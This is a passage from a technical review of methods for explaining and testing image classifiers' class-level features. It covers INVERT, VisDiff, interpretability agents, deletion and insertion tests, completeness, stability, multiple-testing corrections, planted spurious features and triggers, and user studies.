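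The search starts with single concepts, keeps the best, and extends them step by step with "and", "or" and "not". The result can be a list of alternatives, which suits classes whose members have no common feature. But the description with the highest AUC is often very narrow. For one unit in a ResNet18, "recreational vehicle or trailer truck or garbage truck" had an AUC of 0.96 but applied to only 0.3% of the images. A broader description, roughly public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, applied to 1.6% and had an AUC of 0.82. Users can set the minimum share of images that a description must cover.

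Class outputs are a good test of INVERT because the correct description is the class name. INVERT found it for 73.2% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet18 and 86.9% in a DenseNet161. An older method, Network Dissection, found it for about 19% in both networks. This confirms that the search works, but a user learns nothing new about the class. To describe what hummingbird photographs share, INVERT would need a list of concepts that leaves out the class names and includes beaks, feeders and sky.

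The list matters just as much for hidden units. INVERT first described one hidden unit as "African chameleon" because no available concept fitted better. After the researchers added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the description changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", as did a unit that detects boxes. PCX had found the same watermark among the prototypes for that class.

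### Contrasting examples and edited images

The name a language model gives a unit depends on which images it is shown. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of evidence for explaining the features of sparse autoencoders trained on image models. In each trial, GPT-5.6-Terra received an explanation of a feature and two similar photographs, and had to choose the one that activated the feature more, so a random guess would be right half the time.

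The explanation was either a set of images or a single sentence that the same model wrote after seeing those images. The edited images show the same photograph with the feature turned down and up. The table gives results for 200 features of a model applied to photographs of birds.

| Images used | Accuracy with the sentence | Accuracy with the images |
|---|---|---|
| Images that activate the feature strongly | 62.9% | 63.4% |
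| The same, with edited versions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| The same, with images that activate it weakly | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three kinds | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Contrasting examples raised accuracy with the sentence by 4.4 percentage points. Adding edited images to the examples didn't raise it further, but it raised accuracy with images by 3.5 points, so the edits evidently contained useful information that was lost in the sentence. For one feature, the ordinary examples suggested pale tail feathers but were also consistent with a particular tail position or a bird in flight. The edits brightened only the tail, which showed that the feature was pale tail feathers.

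The edits aren't fully reliable either. When Gu and colleagues passed edited images back through the model, the feature had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases.

They also found that CLIP's average score was nearly the same for all four kinds of evidence (0.202 to 0.204), even though some descriptions were clearly more useful. VisDiff uses CLIP to rank its proposals, so its rankings may be unreliable for subtle differences, such as those between similar bird species.

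### True descriptions of features that the classifier ignores

A description can be true of nearly every member of a class without explaining how the classifier works. If the class set comes from true labels, "shows a bird feeder" scores 0.297 whichever model we want to explain. Using assigned labels instead helps little. The score is still 0.297 for the bird model, which ignores feeders. The either-one model also assigns the label to the three feeders without a hummingbird, which raises the score to 33/103, or 0.320, a difference that would be easy to miss.

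Dunlap and colleagues used VisDiff to compare images that two ResNets had misclassified with images that both had classified correctly. One of the top descriptions of the misclassified images was "people interacting with objects". They used an object detector to find images with people, and the ResNet50 was less accurate on these, at 67.2% compared with 70.0% for images without people. But photographs with people may also be more cluttered, so this doesn't show that the people caused the errors.

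Zhong and colleagues ran a more direct test in their 2022 study. Their system reported that the spam in a collection of text messages contained more hyperlinks. They then gave a classifier trained on that collection ten of their own messages that contained links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none of them after the researchers removed the links. Ten messages are a small sample, but the edit provided evidence about the classifier that the system's description of the data did not.

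Automated interpretability agents combine the two. An agent is a language model that can use other programs, such as an image generator, an image editor and the classifier itself. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* describes SAIA, an agent that proposes a feature, makes images to test it, and revises its proposal according to the results. When SAIA reaches a conclusion, it checks whether that conclusion predicts the classifier's scores. If not, it starts a new round of experiments.

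The extra rounds are important because a single edit can mislead the agent, as removing the feeder does with the either-one model. Testing its conclusion on new images, such as one of a feeder alone, gives the agent a chance to correct it.

The researchers tested SAIA on models in which they had planted a dependence, such as a car detector that responds fully only to cars in a city. They could therefore compare SAIA's descriptions with a correct answer. The descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better after each round of reflection, and clearly better than descriptions from three methods without reflection, including an earlier agent called MAIA.

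The scores were lower when the planted dependence was weaker. This is a concern for ordinary classifiers, which may rely only partly on a spurious feature. All the planted features also had names, so the test doesn't show how an agent would handle a feature that is hard to put into words, such as a faint compression artefact. An agent might never propose such a feature, and could instead settle on a visible one that often occurs with it.

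## Testing whether the features found are the right ones

Every method so far can name features that the classifier doesn't use. Several tests can be applied to a list of features, whichever method produced it. Some check whether the classifier uses the features, and others check whether the list is complete, whether running the method again would give the same list, or whether chance alone could explain it.

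### Deletion and insertion

If a heatmap ranks the pixels of a photograph correctly, removing the top-ranked pixels should quickly lower the probability of the class. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. Deletion removes the pixels in order, starting with the most important, and records the class probability after each step. Insertion starts with a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the pixels in the same order.

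We plot the probability against the share of pixels changed, and the score is the area under the curve. A good ranking has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. The table shows the deletion curves of two invented rankings. To get the area, we average each pair of neighbouring probabilities, multiply each average by the step of 0.2, and add up the results.

| Share of pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
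|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ranking B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.53 |

Curves with different shapes can have the same area under them. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the network no longer recognizes the bird at all. This is exactly right only if the probability stays at 1 until then and drops straight to 0. A steady decline from 1 to 0 over the first 54% of the pixels also gives an area of 0.27.

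Petsiuk and colleagues also introduced RISE, an attribution method that covers random parts of an image many times and gives high scores to pixels that were visible when the class probability was high. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

To test a class-level explanation, we can remove the listed features one by one from every member of the class and plot the share that keeps the label. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies a similar test to single texts, removing 5% of the words or word parts at a time and recording how often the label changes rather than how far the probability falls. Removing random features of the same size provides a control.

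### Inputs unlike those in training

A photograph with grey patches is unlike anything in the training data. If the probability of "hummingbird" falls when a patch covers the beak, the cause may be the missing beak or the patch itself. Restoring part of an image can also mislead a classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues note that it may mistake an oval region restored on a plain background for a balloon. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, which avoids such sharp edges. For deletion, they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

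In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking changed substantially depending on what replaced the deleted pixels.

The problem arises even for a model that adds up weighted features. Suppose two features have weights 3 and 1, and their values in an input are 1 and 5. Setting a feature to zero changes the score by its weight times its value, which is 3 for the first feature and 5 for the second. Adding random noise changes the score in proportion to the weight alone, so the first feature has three times the effect of the second. Picard and colleagues prove that, for these models, zero filling favours attributions that multiply the gradient by the input, while noise favours the plain gradient.

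Insertion gave more stable rankings, but about 80% of its score came from images very unlike the training data. The fillings that removed the most information also produced the least natural images. For most fillings, the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the image was all filling.

A high insertion score can also come from a different calculation than the one the network performs on the complete photograph. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, ranked pixels to maximise the insertion score. They then found the channels in a late layer that did most to support the original prediction, switched them off, and repeated the test. 79% to 82% of the insertion score remained, so the selected pixels could produce the label largely without those channels.

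It is safer to repeat the test with several fillings and trust only the results that agree. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses two kinds of filling for this reason, and subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. Testing on real photographs that show the feature without the class, such as those in Spurious ImageNet, requires no filling.

### Completeness

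A list of features can pass a deletion test and still leave out much of what the model uses. Lee and colleagues describe a complete set of concepts as one that is sufficient for the task. We can measure this by comparing the accuracy that the features achieve alone with the accuracy of the model:

completeness = (accuracy from the features − accuracy of a trivial guess) ÷ (accuracy of the model − accuracy of a trivial guess)

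In the invented collection of 1,000 photographs, someone who never answers "hummingbird" is right 90% of the time. The rule "long beak means hummingbird" misses ten hummingbirds and mislabels 45 other photographs, so it is right 94.5% of the time. The model that missed ten hummingbirds and mislabelled three feeders was right 98.7% of the time. The rule improves on the trivial guess by 4.5 percentage points and the model by 8.7, so the completeness of the beak is 4.5/8.7, or 0.52. Without subtracting the trivial guess, it would be 94.5/98.7, or 0.96, which would make the beak seem to explain nearly everything.

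This formula has a flaw as a way to explain a model. A rule that identified every hummingbird correctly would score 10/8.7, or 1.15, because it would avoid the model's mistakes. Measuring agreement with the labels the model assigned gives a maximum score of 1, which only a rule that reproduces those mistakes can reach.

How we get labels from the features also matters. A new classifier trained on them may not work like the original model, so a more direct test is to keep only those features in the input and run the original model, as in the test with six concept crops. Lee and colleagues also warn of leakage, where the numbers that represent concepts carry extra information about the class. Leakage may explain how a model built on random words can be accurate.

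A long enough list of features will always be complete, so completeness means little unless the length of the list is also reported. Plotting completeness against length would show how much each additional feature adds.

### Stability

*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) argues that no one should interpret parts of a model that change under small, reasonable changes to the data or the model. To test the stability of a class-level explanation, we can draw new samples of the class, repeat the search, and count how often it finds each feature.

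Rare features often fail this test because the samples are small. If 5% of hummingbird photographs show a red flower, a random sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none (0.95²⁰). With 100 photographs, the chance is 0.6%. A feature found in some samples of 20 but not others may therefore be real but rare.

A method's random initialization can also change the result, as with autoencoders, so this should be tested separately by rerunning the method with different random seeds. The classifier should stay fixed across these runs unless the claim is about a whole type of model, because a retrained classifier may actually have learned different features.

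A method can give stable results that are wrong. For example, a program that outlines every edge in a photograph gives the same picture each time, but that picture doesn't depend on the classifier. In the study of PCX, activation-based prototypes were more stable than relevance-based ones but much worse at separating similar classes. Picard and colleagues describe a check for this problem, in which researchers gradually replace the network's weights with random numbers. If the heatmaps barely change, they depend on the image rather than on what the network has learned.

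### Testing a thousand candidates

Searching through many features produces some false findings by chance. If 1,000 features have no real link to the class, about 50 will still pass a test at the 5% level. With the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used to compare texts, which has over 61,000 features, the number would be over 3,000.

Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 features are really linked to the class, and that the test has an 80% chance of detecting each one. It finds 16 of them but also flags 49 of the other 980, so three quarters of the findings are false. The table shows the average effect of two remedies.

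| Procedure | Real features found | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Test at the 5% level | 16 | 49 |
| Test again on as many new inputs | 13 | 2.5 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2 | 0.05 |

The second row uses held-out inputs, which were not used in the search. A false finding has only a 5% chance of passing again, while a real one still has an 80% chance. The new inputs have to be independent of the old ones. If a camera at one garden feeder took 30 of the photographs, all 30 should go on the same side of the split, or the second test may confirm a feature peculiar to that garden.

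The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each feature must pass at the 0.005% level. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but here it misses most of the real features. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the results from strongest to weakest and chooses a cut-off so that, on average, at most 5% of the findings are false. The basic version assumes the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

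A third remedy is to shuffle the labels. We leave the photographs and their features unchanged, assign the 100 "hummingbird" labels at random, and repeat the whole search. Anything it finds is then due to chance. After 1,000 shuffles, we keep an original finding only if its score exceeds the best score from at least 950 of them. Because beaks and plumage still occur together in the shuffled data, this method accounts for the overlap between features and can be less strict than Bonferroni. It also covers every step of the search, including any choice of threshold, provided that we repeat those steps for each shuffle.

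All three remedies show only that a feature is linked to the label, not that the model uses it.

### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Researchers can check whether a method finds the features a model uses by planting one in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

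They checked whether each model had learned the planted feature by adding it to images that the model assigned to other classes. They classed a model as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the planted feature's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did. The table compares heatmaps for models that estimate age from hand X-rays. A similarity of 1 means the heatmaps are identical, and values of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals.

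| What the researchers compared | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's heatmap and the tag, in images with the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal models' heatmaps, in images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal models' heatmaps, in images with the tag | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Normal model's heatmap and the tag, in images with the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |

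The last row is the most worrying because gradients highlighted the tag almost as much for a model that ignored it (0.56) as for one that relied on it (0.65). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it. The second row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary images. Guided backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for both models, which would raise no suspicion. The gradients differed more, but the user would usually have no normal model to compare against, and the difference wouldn't show that a tag was involved.

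TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested those concepts by name, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. (A non-significant result doesn't prove that the two are the same.)

The study also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model for use. For spurious models, the median was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. It fell to 2, a clear rejection, only when participants saw TCAV results and already knew about the possible spurious features. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which used a different measure, concluded more optimistically that some explanations may be effective even when the spurious feature is unknown.

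Starting from a class helps here because the planted feature is common in that class's training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which a patch marked one of two classes during training. Methods that use only test images can't reveal the patch if those images don't contain it. The paper's method traces predictions back to pixels in the training images, and it assigned the patch more importance as the model relied on the patch more.

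### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a ResNet50. Four were small patches, such as a smiley that made the network classify images as "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of a jaguar's coat, and four were everyday objects, such as a fork that led to "cicada". The patches and styles worked in 82% to 100% of test images and the objects in 31% to 43%.

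The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a trigger patch, and measured how well the heatmaps matched the patch's position. Most of the methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector. The test was easier than finding an unknown trigger, because someone searching for one would have no images that were known to contain it.

They then tested nine tools that generate pictures of features without needing such images. For each tool, 100 people looked at the pictures and tried to pick the correct trigger from eight options. Another 100 did the same with the pictures from all nine tools together. A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. No single tool led to more than 50% correct answers, and none worked for the visual styles. The people who saw pictures from all nine tools did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

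The real task is probably harder than the survey, because it doesn't come with a list of eight possible answers. Planted triggers also tend to be linked unusually strongly to a label. On the other hand, the tools date from 2023 or earlier, so these results can't show how well newer image generators would do.

### FunnyBirds and its successors

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) is a dataset in which whole parts of an object can be removed. It contains drawings of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Half of the training images lack some parts, so the network is trained on birds with missing parts, such as a beak. If the remaining parts match several species, the network learns to treat all of them as possible.

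A part's true importance is how much the class score falls when that part is removed. Hesse and colleagues compared this importance with the explanations from 24 combinations of method and network. The table lists some of these combinations.

| Method | Network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| RISE | Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
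| BagNet | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Completeness here combines several checks, such as whether the highlighted parts are enough to keep the label and whether removing them changes it. Correctness measures whether the explanation ranks the parts in the right order, and a score of 0.5 means no correlation. Contrastivity measures whether explanations for different species highlight the right parts for each. BagNet, which classifies small patches separately and combines the results, had the highest overall score.

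Correctness was the main weakness. The best score, 0.79, corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.58, and ProtoPNet's score of 0.24 corresponds to a negative correlation. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of the patches that ProtoPNet matched to its prototypes. Only 510 showed a part of the bird that also appeared in the prototype, and 26.3% of the patches showed no part of the bird.

However, the standard for correctness removes one part at a time, which assumes that parts contribute separately. In the either-one model, removing only the bird or only the feeder changes nothing, so both would have an importance of zero. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that real models may not satisfy this assumption. They also trained some of the networks a second time, and the overall scores changed by at most 0.039.

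In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extended the approach to black-and-white images, time series and tables. In a table, they lower one value by a single step on a fixed scale, which always gives a valid input. They measure importance by changing the model's input, so the correct answer describes what the model does even when its predictions are wrong.

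The results for images depended on the measure. DeepLift's importance scores had a similarity of 0.38 to the correct ones, where 1 is perfect, while LIME's had a similarity of 0.29, the lowest of six methods. But LIME was the best at separating relevant from irrelevant areas, with an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.56 for DeepLift. LIME scores whole segments of an image, so it could ignore the background but still misjudge which parts of the bird mattered.

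Other recent tests use more realistic features. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) includes face photographs in which blond hair almost always goes with one gender during training, and tissue images in which the hospital predicts the tumour label. The test images balance these combinations, so a model that relies on the wrong feature makes visible errors. Another of its datasets tests rare features, using 1,000 different numbers that each appear in 0.4% of the images.

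### Can people predict the model?

A correct explanation can still be useless to its readers, so user studies test whether it helps people predict what a model will do with new inputs. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment of this kind on single neurons. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more.

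That experiment cost $12,000, so Klindt and colleagues tried to replace the participants with a program that picks the new image most similar to the strongly activating ones. It predicted people's choices moderately well for early layers of a ResNet50, with an AUC of up to 0.71, and less well for later layers. Class labels depend on the later layers, so the program would be a poor substitute for people in a study of classes.

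To test a class-level explanation, researchers could tell participants that the model looks for beaks and feeders, then ask them to predict which new photographs it will label "hummingbird". The choice of photographs matters because, if the model is right about 95% of them, participants can score 95% by giving the true label and ignoring the explanation. That strategy scores only 50% on photographs the model gets wrong half the time, so any improvement has to come from knowing something about the model.

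A control group should see the same example photographs and labels without the explanation, because people may work out the pattern for themselves. It also helps if an independent team runs the study. In the CRAFT and VisionLogic studies, each team's own method ranked first.

### Agreement with human annotations

Another approach compares the features that a model uses with those that people consider relevant. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, start with the set of pixels G that a person has marked, usually the object itself, and the set S that an attribution method marks as important. (This S is a set of pixels, not the class set.) They compute three scores:

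ground truth coverage = |G ∩ S| ÷ |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| ÷ |S|

intersection over union = |G ∩ S| ÷ |G ∪ S|

Here |G| is the number of pixels in G, G ∩ S contains the pixels in both sets, and G ∪ S contains the pixels in either. If a person marks 100 pixels as the bird, the attribution method marks 50, and 40 are in both sets, the scores are 0.40, 0.80 and 40/110 ≈ 0.36. The model seems to rely mostly on the bird, but only on part of it.

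With these scores, researchers can sort thousands of images instead of inspecting a few heatmaps. Boggust and colleagues combine the scores with the model's answers to define eight patterns. In the "distractor" pattern, the model answers incorrectly and the important pixels lie in the surroundings. Correct answers with low scores are also informative. For example, the model correctly identified an electric locomotive, but the important pixels were in the train tracks. Sorting all hummingbird photographs by saliency coverage might similarly put those with feeders at the top of the list.

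### Why agreement and faithfulness can diverge

The feeder model ignores the bird, so a faithful heatmap highlights the feeder and has a saliency coverage of 0. A heatmap that always highlights the largest animal has a saliency coverage of 1, even though it is wrong about the model. Ranking explanation methods by agreement with people would therefore favour the second heatmap. Petsiuk and colleagues make the same point about a classifier that recognises cars by the road. Boggust and colleagues treat the faithfulness of attributions as a separate question.

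Low agreement between heatmaps and human annotations can mean that the model uses the wrong features or that the heatmaps are wrong. It is therefore useful for finding spurious features only after edits have confirmed that the heatmaps faithfully reflect what the model uses. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) uses human annotations in this way, but acknowledges that its scores have not been validated against known spurious features, which are rarely available on a large scale.

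Murdoch and colleagues distinguish how well a model fits the data from how well an interpretation describes the model. A claim about hummingbirds depends on both, while a claim about the classifier depends only on the second. The table matches some common claims to suitable tests.

| Claim | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Most members of the class have the feature | Count it in new members of the class |
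| The feature distinguishes the class | Compare new class and contrast sets, with a correction for the number of candidates |
| The model uses the feature | Edit the feature in real inputs, with a control edit of similar size |
| The feature alone is enough for the label | Show the model inputs with the feature but without the class |
| The list leaves out little | Measure how many assigned labels the features recover |
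| The explanation helps people | Ask them to predict the model's labels, including its mistakes |

Planted features test a method rather than a particular finding. Finding 11 of 12 planted patches is a good reason to try a method on a new classifier. But if the method then identifies feeders as a feature the classifier uses, someone still has to test this by adding feeders to some photographs and removing them from others, because real feeders may be harder to detect than planted patches.
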